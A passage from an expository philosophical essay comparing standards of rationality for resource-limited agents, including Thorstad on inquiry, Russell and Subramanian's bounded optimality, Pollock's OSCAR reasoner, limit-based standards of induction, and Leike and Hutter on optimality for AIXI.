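The example also shows that the details of the protocol matter. The side arguing against a contract could win every dispute by denying every premise, because the default favours it. The designer could require reasons for a denial, or appoint a judge to rule on disputed premises. Without the default, the program might have to decide for whichever side was ahead when the turns ran out, which would give an unfair advantage to a side that always had the last turn. Prakken's other open problems include whether different issues in a dispute should require different levels of proof, and whether the parties should be able to argue about the protocol itself. Running a protocol correctly is therefore not enough for a program to meet the "fair and effective" condition.

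### Judging an inquiry and a belief separately

In *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, starts from Simon's distinction and argues that theories of bounded rationality need an account of how to inquire. His work belongs to a recent movement in epistemology that studies inquiry as well as belief, including how people should gather evidence, when they should double-check, and what they should pay attention to.

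*The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* ("zetetic" means "to do with inquiry") argues that questions about how to inquire are about agents with limits. An agent that already had all the relevant evidence couldn't gather any more, and one that never made mistakes wouldn't need to double-check. An agent that could attend to everything at once with no downside should do so.

Thorstad notes that some philosophers recognise two kinds of rationality, one for agents with limits and another for ideal agents. One of them, Jennifer Carr, has suggested that theories of ideal rationality should give up the principle that if you ought to do something, you can do it. Someone who accepts this can say that believing all the consequences of your beliefs is an ideal, even though nobody can achieve it. Pollock needn't object, since he allows people to define "rationality" that way, though he isn't interested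 in that kind of rationality.

Thorstad distinguishes two interpretations of Simon's idea. On the indirect interpretation, a belief is rational if a rational process of inquiry produced it. This is how he reads Simon's definition of procedurally rational behaviour as the outcome of appropriate deliberation. The stronger view in Prakken's slides has the same form. On the direct interpretation, which Thorstad prefers, we judge the inquiry and the belief separately, so one can be rational and the other irrational.

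His examples use evidentialism, a traditional theory on which a belief is rational if the agent's total evidence supports it and the agent bases it on that evidence. Gertrude, who runs security for a shop, has 17 hours of video of a customer named Bonnie. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence that Bonnie has been shoplifting, but she watches the other 16 hours anyway. Nothing makes the extra effort worthwhile, so her inquiry is wasteful and irrational. Her belief that Bonnie is a thief is still rational, because her evidence strongly supports it. This is a good objection to the indirect interpretation, since it would be odd to say that Gertrude should doubt Bonnie's guilt because she spent too long establishing it.

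The opposite happens in Thorstad's example of Loeb, who is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all favour Mainz, so he stops and concludes that Mainz is bigger. Thorstad stipulates that everything Loeb knows, taken together, supports the other answer. Loeb inquired sensibly, given how little the question mattered to him, but his belief is irrational by the evidentialist standard.

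Thorstad thinks that in cases like Loeb's, the judgment about the inquiry is usually more informative. He cites an experiment by Mani and colleagues in which people imagined that their car needed a $1,500 repair and then did a reasoning task. Imagining the repair didn't affect how well-off people performed, but people who were short of money did substantially worse. He thinks they were busy with a more urgent problem. He also imagines a mother named Fatima, who is worrying about how to heat her home and picks the brand of beans she recognises. She has seen the prices and weights, and dividing them would show her that another brand is much cheaper. Calling her belief about the beans irrational might be correct, but it would miss that she was right to save her attention for the heating.

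*Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, Thorstad's post summarising the book's theory, says that the right inquiry is the one that promotes the most value, which on his preferred reading means expected value given the agent's total evidence. An agent is rational if it pursues the right inquiry for the reasons that make it right. Knowledge and understanding count as valuable in themselves, along with things like health and wealth. The next post, *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)*, adds that a good theory of bounded rationality should be sensitive to stakes, so that, other things being equal, it is better to think quickly about less important matters and slowly about more important ones. This explains why the robot should keep thinking before it cuts the wire.

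Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* collects critics' essays on the book with Thorstad's replies. Alexandra Peláez objects that an inquiry can be good or bad as an inquiry, whether or not it is worth pursuing. Someone who looks into a conspiracy theory may be wasting time, but can still do it well or badly, depending on how they treat sources and counterevidence. Thorstad replies that inquiry may have internal standards like these, but that this doesn't show there is a special epistemic sense in which someone ought to inquire one way and not another. Decisions about which cereal to buy have similar standards, and few people think those are epistemic.

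### Where Thorstad and Pollock disagree

Pollock and Thorstad both reject demands that ignore an agent's limits. For Pollock, the limits affect which beliefs are justified, since an agent's beliefs need only reflect the arguments it has built so far. Thorstad can accept evidentialism about belief and apply the limits to inquiry instead. If Loeb has handled his two dozen facts correctly and hasn't thought of any defeater, his belief is justified in Pollock's sense, though irrational by the evidentialist standard because of things he knows but hasn't called to mind. So the evidentialist's rational belief is closer to Pollock's warranted belief than to his justified belief.

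Pollock and Thorstad also explain mistakes differently. Pollock compares what people do with the rules they already have, and thinks that people who choose the wrong cards in Wason's experiment know how to reason correctly but fail to do it. Thorstad asks whether what people do is worth doing, and argues that these choices are often a sensible way of gathering evidence because they give people information about how likely the hypothesis is.

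Their deepest disagreement is about whether a standard of rationality must be one that an agent can follow. Another critic in the Syndicate symposium, Z Quanbeck, argues that Thorstad's standard is too demanding because, if the right inquiry is always the one with the most expected value, most people are highly irrational inquirers. They read celebrity gossip, for example, when they could be finding out how to do more good. This would undermine Thorstad's attempt to show that many apparent biases are rational. Thorstad replies that every theory that requires agents to do the best they can is hard to comply with, and that people can often find good options even when they can't identify the best one. He adds that we could treat rationality as a matter of degree.

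Pollock's objection to decision theory applies here too, because an agent can't compare all possible inquiries, just as it can't compare all possible actions. An agent can still meet Thorstad's standard if habit or a rule of thumb happens to lead it to the best inquiry. But it often couldn't tell whether it had met the standard, and it couldn't use the standard to decide what to think about next. Thorstad can accept this, because his account of what makes an inquiry right needn't also be a method for choosing one. Pollock, however, holds that a rule of procedural rationality must be able to direct an agent's reasoning.

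## The case for judging results under a deadline

A standard for judging results doesn't have to direct an agent's reasoning, because designers use it to choose between programs. A designer can run two programs on the same machine, see which produces better results by the deadline, and install that one, even if neither program contains any rule about how to be rational.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian turned this view into a mathematical theory. They were concerned first with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". They held that reasoning matters only because it helps an agent find the right action in time.

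Russell and Subramanian reject a standard they call calculative rationality, which a program meets if it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started deliberating. This is a limit standard for decisions instead of beliefs. A chess program that always chooses the right move meets it, even if it takes 10^50 times too long. Herbert Simon had objected to unlimited rationality in economics much earlier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* credits him with introducing the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. But Russell and Subramanian think his work on settling for a good-enough solution didn't produce a general method for designing agents.

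### The best program for a machine

Bounded optimality is a property of programs. Its definition uses these symbols:

- M is a machine, and L_M is the finite set of programs it can run.
- E is an environment, with a starting state, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state.
- U is a utility function, which assigns a number to the whole history of the environment's states. It can therefore reward acting in time as well as acting well.
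- V(l, M, E) is the utility of the history that results when M runs program l in E.
- p(E) is the probability that the agent will face E.

A program is bounded optimal if no other program in L_M has a higher expected value:

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

The sum runs over all the environments the agent might face, and "argmax" selects a program that makes the sum as large as possible. Because there are many environments, a lucky guess in one of them adds little to the sum.

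A perfectly rational agent responds to its perceptions in the best possible way, whether or not a real machine could respond that way. In tournament chess, a program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end. On a real computer it would lose on time, so its play wouldn't be perfect. Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviours, which some program eventually produces, from the much smaller set of feasible behaviours, which some program produces at the right moment on a given machine.

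A bounded-optimal program always exists, because L_M is finite, but it can be very hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Pollock argues that even the search for optimal plans is completely intractable for an agent such as a rover exploring an unknown planet. He proposes that the agent instead judge a new plan by whether it improves the overall plan it already has. Bounded optimality doesn't require the rover to search for the best plan, since a program that improves its plans bit by bit might be the best one for its machine, but somebody still has to find that program.

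The best program for a limited machine may follow a different strategy from an unlimited agent's, rather than a rougher version of it. If two unlimited players know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory also have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, provided each is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

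### Two reasoners and a deadline

Suppose two programs answer yes-or-no questions. Reasoner A is right 55% of the time after 1 second, 70% after 10 seconds and 99% after 1,000 seconds, and is always right in the limit. Its accuracy doesn't change between the times given. Reasoner B is right 85% of the time from the first second and never improves.

| Deadline | A is right | B is right | Better reasoner |
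|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 55% | 85% | B |
| 10 seconds | 70% | 85% | B |
| 100 seconds | 70% | 85% | B |
| 1,000 seconds | 99% | 85% | A |
| none (in the limit) | 100% | 85% | A |

A standard based only on the limit ranks A first in every row, but someone who has to act within 15 minutes should use B.

Often there is no deadline, but waiting is expensive. Suppose a right answer is worth $100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each second of delay costs a fixed amount. B should answer after 1 second, while A should stop at whichever of its three times leaves the most money on average:

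| Cost per second | When A should stop | A's average return | B's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 1,000 seconds | $98.00 | $85.00 |
| 1 cent | 1,000 seconds | $89.00 | $84.99 |
| 2 cents | 1,000 seconds | $79.00 | $84.98 |
| 10 cents | 10 seconds | $69.00 | $84.90 |

B is the better choice when delay costs more than about 1.4 cents a second, because A's extra 14 percentage points are worth $14 but take another 999 seconds.

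Russell and Subramanian prove a general version of both results for agents that run a series of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. If the agent knows its deadline, it can do no better than run the single best procedure that finishes in time. If each second of delay instead lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, it can do no better than run the procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the loss from its running time.

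When the agent doesn't know its deadline, it may do better by combining procedures. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 10 seconds or 2,000 seconds. A would be right 84.5% of the time and B 85%. A third program, C, could run B for the first second and then run A, keeping B's answer until A's 1,000-second answer is ready. C would be right 85% of the time at the short deadline and 99% at the long one, for an average of 92%.

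### Stopping early and the value of thinking longer

C is a simple anytime algorithm, meaning one that returns its best answer so far whenever you stop it. The term goes back to work by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy in 1988. Many game-playing programs work this way. They look one move ahead, then two, then three, and if time runs out they play the best move from the last search they finished.

A performance profile shows how good an algorithm's answer would be if you stopped it at any given moment. C's profile is 85% from 1 second until 1,001 seconds, and 99% after that. It never falls, because C returns the answer from the method known in advance to be more reliable. You can also stop Pollock's defeasible reasoner at any stage and use its current beliefs, but its answer to a given question is not guaranteed to be better at a later stage. The earlier robot, for instance, gave up a correct belief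 about an object's colour when it considered the lamp, and recovered that belief only after further reasoning. Such a reasoner may still improve on average over many questions, depending on which defeaters it tends to find first.

An agent that can stop at any time has to decide when to stop. The value of a further computation is the expected improvement in the agent's action minus the cost of the time the computation takes. Consider again the robot that has to cut the red wire in a machine. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the wire only looks red, that the robot's notes would reveal this, and that cutting the wrong wire would destroy $1,000 worth of equipment. Reading the notes then saves $50 on average. If reading them takes 5 seconds and each second costs $1, the value of reading them is $45, so the robot should do it. If the robot would cut the same wire whatever the notes contained,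 reading them would only waste $5.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after accounting for the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best possible deliberation for each decision is often harder than the original decision. They avoid the problem by choosing the whole program in advance. The best program for a machine might estimate the value of some computations, use a rule of thumb for others, and do neither for the rest. It needs to include reasoning about its own reasoning only as far as this improves its results.

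### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. Letters arrive one at a time, at unpredictable intervals. A letter is worth 1 in the correct bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin, for a value that the designer sets. If it hasn't dealt with a letter before the next one arrives, it jams. In the design Russell and Subramanian study, a signal announces the next letter, and the machine prevents a jam by acting immediately on the best reading it has.

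The machine can choose from 40 neural networks, which take between 1 and 40 seconds to run. A network that takes t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is about 59% for 1 second, 83% for 2 and 93% for 3. Russell and Subramanian simulated the best sequence of networks and compared it with three simpler designs. One used the single best network. The other two used networks that would finish before the next letter arrived in 50% and 90% of cases, respectively. All three rejected the letter if the network didn't finish in time.

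The best sequence and the best single network both performed best overall at around six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the intervals between letters became less regular, because a quick network in the sequence had usually produced some answer even when the next letter came early. C beats A and B for the same reason when the deadline is uncertain.

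The simulation used a simple formula for accuracy, and its designers knew how often letters arrived. Still, it shows that one can prove a program optimal for its machine, at least when the only choice is which procedures to run and in what order.

### Adding speed instead of time

Proving that a more complicated program is exactly optimal may be hopeless. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant differences in speed. Let n measure how hard an environment is, such as the number of cities in a travelling-salesman problem. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of difficulty n, and let kM be a version of the machine that is k times faster. Program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n > n₀:

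V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

In other words, on all hard enough problems, l on the faster machine does at least as well as any program on the original one. (A version that uses average values instead of worst cases is similar.)

This is also a limit, but here the problems get harder while every deadline stays the same. Russell and Subramanian explain that they speed up the machine because simply letting the program run k times longer would make no sense. Their programs control when they stop, and a late answer may be worthless.

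Suppose A and B are the only programs available and the deadline is 1 second. If A takes equally long on every question, it passes the asymptotic test, because on a machine 1,000 times faster it would reach 99% within the deadline. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that passes unless the required speedup, k, were enormous, but a buyer might well consider 1,000 enormous. Now suppose A's running time doubles with each step in difficulty, while B's stays at 1 second. No fixed increase in speed will let A match B on hard enough questions, so A fails the test, although it is still always right in the limit.

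The asymptotic standard is useful in practice when a designer doesn't know the deadline. Suppose the designer has the best program for each known deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. A machine can run these programs one after another and return the best answer so far. If the deadline turns out to be t seconds, the first program on the list designed for at least t seconds takes less than 2t. Running it and all the earlier ones takes less than 4t, so a machine four times faster finishes them by the deadline. Russell and Subramanian prove that a program built this way is asymptotically bounded optimal for any distribution of deadlines, as long as a signal announces the deadline. In their mail-sorting simulation, such a program on a machine four times faster did better than the optimal sequence on the original machine at every arrival rate they tried.

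Asymptotic bounded optimality guarantees nothing about any particular problem, because n₀, the problem complexity above which the guarantee holds, can be arbitrarily large. Someone with a moderately hard problem and a deadline still has to find out how well the program does on that problem in the time available.

### Pollock's objection to Russell

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define a rational agent as one that "does the right thing". They say that, as a first approximation, the right action is the one that will make the agent most successful. Pollock (2000) argues in *Rational cognition in OSCAR* that this account works for some agents but can't explain rationality in others.

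Pollock distinguishes two kinds of agent. Goal-oriented agents, such as the mail sorter, carry out narrowly defined tasks, and it makes little difference how they do it. Anthropomorphic agents help people fairly directly with their own thinking, so they must draw conclusions and make decisions that are rational by human standards. Pollock designed OSCAR as an architecture for anthropomorphic agents.

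You could treat an anthropomorphic agent as a goal-oriented one whose goal is to be rational. Pollock doubts that anyone could measure how well it achieved this goal. But even if someone could, he argues, the measure wouldn't explain what rationality is. Suppose a hospital is evaluating a program that helps doctors think through diagnoses, and scores it by the share of its conclusions that are rational. To calculate the score, the hospital must already be able to tell whether each conclusion was rational given the patient's notes. The measure therefore presupposes a standard for single conclusions, which a theory of rationality was supposed to provide.

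Russell could reply that the hospital should use a different score, such as the number of patients who recover, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a conclusion was rational. Programs that reason carefully about the notes will score well if that helps patients, but if a quick rule of thumb helps them more, it is hard to see why the hospital should prefer the careful reasoner.

This reply fits Pollock's own view that designers should judge a way of forming beliefs by how much it helps the agent achieve its goal. He thinks even true beliefs are valuable only insofar as they help with this. Someone walking across a lawn does better with a rule of thumb about not stepping over tricycles than with a correct solution to a problem in quantum mechanics. So he and Russell largely agree about how to choose a design, but they disagree about whether the rationality of each belief is a further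 question once the agent is running.

Pollock has a better argument when the agent's work is broad. He points out that designers of a narrow system usually know which answers they want from it. As the range of situations widens, designers find it harder to specify the right answers in advance, and he thinks they then basically want the agent's conclusions to be rational. A program that advises on diagnoses, contracts and mathematical proofs has no single measure of success like the number of patients who recover.

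This objection holds only for measures of success that reward rationality itself or something close to it, so it doesn't show that every measure must presuppose a standard for single conclusions. For example, doctors might want the program to give them good reasons as well as correct diagnoses. Its designers would then need an account of what makes a reason good, which they couldn't get by counting recoveries.

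### Who chooses the environments and the utilities

A program is bounded optimal only for a particular machine, set of environments and utility function. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent because it defines the problem the designer has to solve.

Changing the value of a rejected letter can change which program is best for the mail sorter, even with the same hardware and letters. If a rejected letter is worth 0.5, the 1-second network is worth using because it is right 59% of the time. If a rejected letter is worth 0.9, the machine should reject a letter rather than act on a reading that is less than 90% reliable, so the fastest useful network takes 3 seconds.

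A designer can learn some of the missing facts from sample episodes. Russell and Subramanian show how to train decision procedures on these episodes, estimate their quality and build a program from them. If each procedure is within 2 percentage points of the best procedure with the same running time, and each estimate is within 1 point of the true value, the program is within 4 points of the best sequence of such procedures. This assumes that the samples resemble what the agent will meet later. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that this assumption is too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it later faces.

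Practice on sample letters can't show how bad it is to reject one. Someone has to decide that, and Pollock thinks there is no privileged goal by which to evaluate every agent. Russell later argued that designers can't reliably write down everything people care about, so a machine should treat human objectives as something it still has to learn and look to people for guidance. That is a sensible design for a machine whose utilities are uncertain, but showing that it is the best design still requires a way to score it.

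Defenders of the other two standards avoid this problem, at least when they judge beliefs. Whether the swan program's conclusion is justified or warranted doesn't depend on how much its readers would mind a mistake. A defender of bounded optimality can answer that it should when the program is deciding whether to print the conclusion or keep thinking.

### Explaining human behaviour

Psychologists use bounded optimality to explain how people think. "Rational analysis" explains behaviour as a good solution to the problems people face. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) apply Russell and Subramanian's idea by adding limits on information processing to such explanations. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and others have since developed a closely related approach called "resource-rational analysis". A researcher makes assumptions about people's environment, goals and mental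 limits, works out the best strategy under those assumptions, and compares it with what people do.

Simon's guessing experiment shows how this might work. People who looked for a pattern in a random sequence were right 58% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if they had always guessed the more common symbol. Suppose that some of the sequences people meet in life have a pattern, that anyone who looks for it predicts perfectly, and that always guessing the more common symbol is right 70% of the time on every sequence. Looking for patterns is then the better policy if more than about 29% of sequences have one.

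The explanation is only as good as the evidence for that share. A researcher who could choose the share freely could make the same guesses look rational or irrational, so the estimate must rest on evidence other than those guesses.

There may also be a better strategy that people could easily follow. Over 1,000 guesses, someone who looked for a pattern for the first 100 and then always guessed the more common symbol would be right about 69% of the time on the random sequence, and would still have had a chance to find a pattern if one existed. People who keep looking for all 1,000 guesses would count as resource-rational only if some drawback or limit made it hard for them to stop.

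## Whether a limit standard can guide the design of an agent

A limit standard does not require the designer to choose environments or utilities, because it depends only on what the agent's answers converge to. The usual objection is that, for the same reason, it gives the designer no guidance about any answer the agent gives today.

### Changing the first million answers

Suppose a program's answers to some question settle on x from stage N on. If we replace its first million answers with any others, the new sequence still settles on x by stage N or stage 1,000,001, whichever is later. A standard that depends only on the limit must therefore pass both sequences or fail both, so it doesn't rule out any answer at any of the first million stages. The same argument works for the first billion.

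The swan program could print "no" a million times for no reason before settling on "yes", and it would still reach the same limit as a program that reasoned carefully from the start. The limit standard does rule out some overall methods of answering. For example, a sceptic who never generalises from black ravens fails it if all ravens are black. But if the owner is going to switch the swan program off after a million steps, nothing the program does in that time can show that it would have failed the standard.

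### Reichenbach's rule

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction by its behavior in the limit. If m of n trials have succeeded, his "straight rule" estimates the long-run frequency of success as m/n. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte, 2001) explains that Reichenbach argued the rule's estimates converge to the limit of the observed frequency if that limit exists, and that no rule can find a limit that does not exist.

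The trouble, in the words of the philosopher Cory Juhl, is that "too many other rules are just as good" by this test. One of them adds 3/n to the observed frequency:

| Successes | Trials | Straight rule | Rule that adds 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| 60 | 100 | 0.600 | 0.630 |
| 1,800 | 3,000 | 0.600 | 0.601 |

(The second rule needs a cap at 1, because 10 successes in 10 trials would otherwise give 1.3.) The number 3 is arbitrary. After 6 successes in 10 trials, a rule that adds 4/n gives an estimate of 1, a rule that subtracts 6/n gives 0, and other numbers give every estimate in between. All these rules converge to the right frequency, so someone who has seen 10 trials can't use convergence alone to decide what to expect.

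In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), Wesley Salmon tried to rescue the straight rule with two further conditions. The first, normalisation, requires the estimates for success and failure to add up to 1. After 6 successes in 10 trials, adding 3/n to both frequencies gives 0.9 and 0.7, which add up to 1.6. Adding 3/n to the frequency of success and subtracting it from the frequency of failure would meet this condition, but someone who swapped the words "success" and "failure" would then get different estimates from the same trials. Salmon's second condition, linguistic invariance, rules this out.

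These conditions apply to the estimates at every stage, so they add a standard for finite time, but they still allow more than one rule. For example, a rule that ignores the first half of the trials gives estimates that add up to 1, doesn't depend on what the outcomes are called, and converges whenever the straight rule does. After 10 trials, its estimate for success is 1 if the last five were all successes, whatever happened in the first five. Schulte reports that Salmon himself concluded that Reichenbach's argument needed additional norms of inductive rationality that don't come from convergence.

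### Counting changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, Schulte and other learning theorists have a different reply. They add further goals to convergence, such as changing one's mind as few times as possible. They illustrate this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. You examine emeralds one at a time, and you know that either they are all green, or they are green until some point and blue from then on. If the first blue one is emerald number t, call the whole series grue(t). Here are three rules that always settle on the right answer:

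| Rule | Guess while every emerald so far is green | Most changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | all green | 1 |
| Grue-first | grue(3) until the third emerald, then all green | 2 |
| Cautious | no opinion for 1,000 emeralds, then all green | 1 |

The natural rule changes its guess only if a blue emerald turns up, and a blue emerald settles the question. The grue-first rule has to give up grue(3) if the third emerald is green, and it may have to change its guess again if a blue one turns up later. The cautious rule does as well as the natural one, because moving from no opinion to an opinion doesn't count as a change of mind. Schulte points out that a sceptic can put off generalising for as long as she likes and be just as reliable in the long run.

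Schulte therefore adds a speed requirement. A rule meets it if no other reliable rule settles at least as early in every case and earlier in some. The cautious rule fails because the natural rule never settles later and sometimes settles sooner. Schulte and Kelly prove that the natural rule is the only reliable rule that meets the speed requirement and keeps the maximum number of changes as low as possible.

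Counting changes of mind constrains what an agent should believe now. For example, an agent that has seen two green emeralds shouldn't guess grue(3). The count provides this constraint only because it isn't a limit standard. Replacing an agent's first million answers doesn't affect its limit, but it can add about a million changes of mind.

The reply also applies to an agent that is waiting for its own arguments instead of new data. Pollock's reasoner assumes that a formula has no proof until it finds one, so it changes its mind at most once. A reasoner that started by assuming there was a proof would eventually have to give up that assumption if none appeared, and might then find one after all, changing its mind twice. Counting changes of mind therefore favours Pollock's default. But suppose that nine in ten of the formulas an agent meets are theorems with proofs too long to find before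 its deadline. The default would then give the wrong answer nine times out of ten. The criterion misses this because it depends only on the worst case, not on how common each case is.

The analysis's recommendation also depends on which possibilities the inquirer takes seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for some other sets of colour hypotheses, the same analysis favours guessing that emeralds are grue after seeing only green ones. Counting every change of hypothesis also penalises correcting a mistake, so Konstantin Genin and Kelly prefer to minimise only the changes that replace a true hypothesis with a false one.

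The criterion doesn't help in Reichenbach's own case. Suppose you know only that the long-run frequency is either 0.4 or 0.6. If a rule always settles on the right one, you can show it trials with 40% successes until it guesses 0.4, as it eventually must. You can then show it enough successes to pull the overall frequency up towards 0.6, until it guesses 0.6. You can repeat this as many times as you like before you let the frequency settle. No reliable rule therefore has a maximum number of changes, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the straight rule to the one that adds 3/n.

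### Guaranteed rates

Another way to constrain an agent's short-run behavior is to require it to converge at a guaranteed rate. If trials are independent and success is equally likely in each, a standard result guarantees with 95% confidence that the straight rule's estimate is within 0.05 of the true frequency after 738 trials. For the rule that adds 3/n, the margin is only slightly wider, at 0.054. After 10 trials, though, the straight rule's estimate is guaranteed only to be within 0.43, so its estimate of 0.6 is well within the margin even if the true frequency is 0.9.

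The guarantee depends on the trials being independent. Reichenbach assumed only that the frequency has a limit, and on that assumption no rule can guarantee how fast its estimates will approach the limit. Whatever the results of the first million trials, the limit could still be 0, if every later trial is a failure, or 1, if every later trial is a success.

Only some rates escape the objection about the first million answers. A rate that specifies the error allowed after a definite number of trials is a standard for finite time, because changing the early answers can violate it. But theorists often give rates only up to an unknown constant, for example that the error is at most C/√n for some C. An estimate of a frequency can't be wrong by more than 1, so if C is at least 1,000, any first million estimates satisfy the condition, and such a rate is still a limit standard.

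### Learning in time

Logical induction seems to offer more, because it has been proved that a reasoner can learn to price provable claims close to $1 before proving them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* concludes from this that a logical inductor learns to trust its own deductive process. If that process is consistent, the reasoner comes to expect it to stay consistent for any period you specify, however long.

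The theorem covers an endless series of deadlines. Each day the agent gets a new question and has to answer it that day, usually long before it could find a proof. For any margin of error, the agent misses by more than that margin on only finitely many days. Pollock's standard instead uses ordinary convergence, where the agent has unlimited time to answer one fixed question.

An agent that will face such a series forever has good reason to want this guarantee. But Garrabrant and colleagues promise only that the reasoner will recognise the pattern after "some finite time N", and N can be later than the agent's last question. A logical inductor also remains one if you change its prices on finitely many days, even all of the first million. So timely learning is still a limit standard, though a more useful one for an agent that has to keep answering.

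### Reasoning from defeated conclusions

No sensible designer would build a program that starts by giving a million arbitrary answers, but the reason to avoid one can't come from a limit standard. The standard is more useful for choosing a program's structure, because some structures give wrong answers however long they run.

Pollock's example concerns a reasoner that stops reasoning from a defeated conclusion unless something reinstates it. This seems sensible, since any further reasoning would rest on a conclusion that it doesn't believe. Suppose a robot has two maintenance logs, X and Y. If it assumes that X is accurate, it can infer in five steps that Y is corrupted. If it assumes that Y is accurate, it can infer in eight steps that X is corrupted. The last step of each argument undercuts the first step of the other. If the arguments are equally strong, they defeat each other collectively,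 and the robot shouldn't believe either conclusion.

If the robot takes turns between the arguments, beginning with X, it finishes the X argument at its ninth step, when the Y argument is half built:

| Steps taken | Robot that stops at defeated conclusions | Robot that keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | believes log Y is corrupted | believes log Y is corrupted |
| 13 | has abandoned the Y argument and still believes it | finishes the Y argument and believes neither |
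| 1 million | still believes log Y is corrupted | believes neither |

The first robot never reaches the end of the Y argument, which is the only part that could reinstate its beginning. If the Y argument had been the shorter one, the robot would have believed forever that log X was corrupted.

Pollock's argument uses i.d.e.-adequacy, his requirement that a reasoner's beliefs eventually settle on what is warranted:

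1. An adequate reasoner must eventually give up every unwarranted conclusion that interests it, and never return to it.
2. If the last step of each of two equally strong arguments defeats an early step of the other, and nothing else bears on them, neither conclusion is warranted.
3. A reasoner that stops reasoning from defeated conclusions abandons whichever of these arguments it hasn't finished when it completes the other.
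4. It therefore never finds the defeater for the completed argument, and believes that argument's conclusion forever.
5. So an adequate reasoner has to go on reasoning from conclusions that are defeated.

Pollock calls a reasoner "flag-based" if it marks a conclusion as defeated and carries on. A faster computer or a later deadline wouldn't help the robot that stops, so the designer has found a fault that testing at short deadlines could easily miss.

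Pollock draws another design lesson from the fact that such a reasoner may never finish. In his later account of OSCAR, he says that an agent can set a problem aside once it has found a solution, but must never forget the problem, because it may need to return to it if further reasoning uncovers a difficulty with the solution or a new problem interacts with it.

Someone who judges robots by their results under a deadline could still prefer the one that stops. It spends no time on defeated conclusions, and if long arguments that defeat each other are rare in its work, the time it saves may outweigh an occasional permanent mistake. Pollock has shown that this design can't be adequate, but he hasn't shown that an adequate design always does better.

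### What adequacy leaves open

Adequacy doesn't determine which line of reasoning to pursue first. OSCAR keeps its possible next inferences in a queue, and Pollock says the designer can change the details of the ordering without changing the architecture. He expects the order to depend on how well supported each conclusion is and how much the agent cares about the question. He also allows undefeated conclusions some precedence over defeated ones.

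The limit standard does require the queue to give defeated conclusions some share of the robot's steps. If undefeated conclusions always go first, and there are always more of them, the robot never reaches the defeated ones and again believes forever that log Y is corrupted. Giving the defeated ones one step in every thousand avoids this, and the robot completes the Y argument in about 4,000 further steps. With one step in every million, it takes about 4 million. Both queues eventually lead to the right conclusion, but a robot that has to act after 100 steps will act on the wrong one under either of them. Any share above zero is enough for adequacy, so the designer needs another criterion to choose the share.

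The same goes for choices that decide whether a reasoner is usable. One rule of logic allows you to infer "P or Q" from P, for any Q. If OSCAR applied this rule to everything it believed, it would produce endless useless disjunctions. Pollock therefore has it apply the rule only backwards. To find out whether "Q or R" is true, it looks for an argument for Q or an argument for R. A reasoner that used the rule in both directions could still be adequate, provided it eventually made every other inference, but it would be too slow to use.

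The way the program stores its arguments matters too. With a separate node for each argument, a conclusion that rests on 10 premises, each supported by two arguments, needs 2^10 (1,024) nodes. *Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter on OSCAR's implementation, describes a more compact graph in which the conclusion has one node with links to its different supports. The chapter defines defeat in the compact graph so that both graphs leave the same conclusions undefeated. The two graphs are therefore equivalent by any standard based only on which conclusions the agent believes at a given stage or in the limit, but the amount of work the agent completes in a fixed time can differ greatly between them.

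### When early actions can't be undone

An agent that only forms beliefs can recover from a million bad answers, but one that acts may be unable to recover from bad early actions, because they can change what it is able to do later.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, here between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected future reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, looked for a sense in which an agent could be optimal if it must cope with any computable environment. They focused mainly on AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had proposed as a standard for artificial intelligence. AIXI, which no program can compute exactly, gives every computable environment some prior probability, updates these probabilities as it learns,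 and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

They found a problem with every notion of optimality that they considered, including these:

| Notion | What it requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal in the true environment | the highest possible value there | the agent must know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | every policy passes |
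| Balanced Pareto optimality | the highest average value, weighted by the prior | it depends on the choice of prior |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | on average over time, the shortfall from the best available value goes to zero | an agent can achieve it by walking into traps |

Every policy is Pareto optimal because, for any two policies that choose different actions at some point, some environment rewards the first forever from then on and gives the second nothing.

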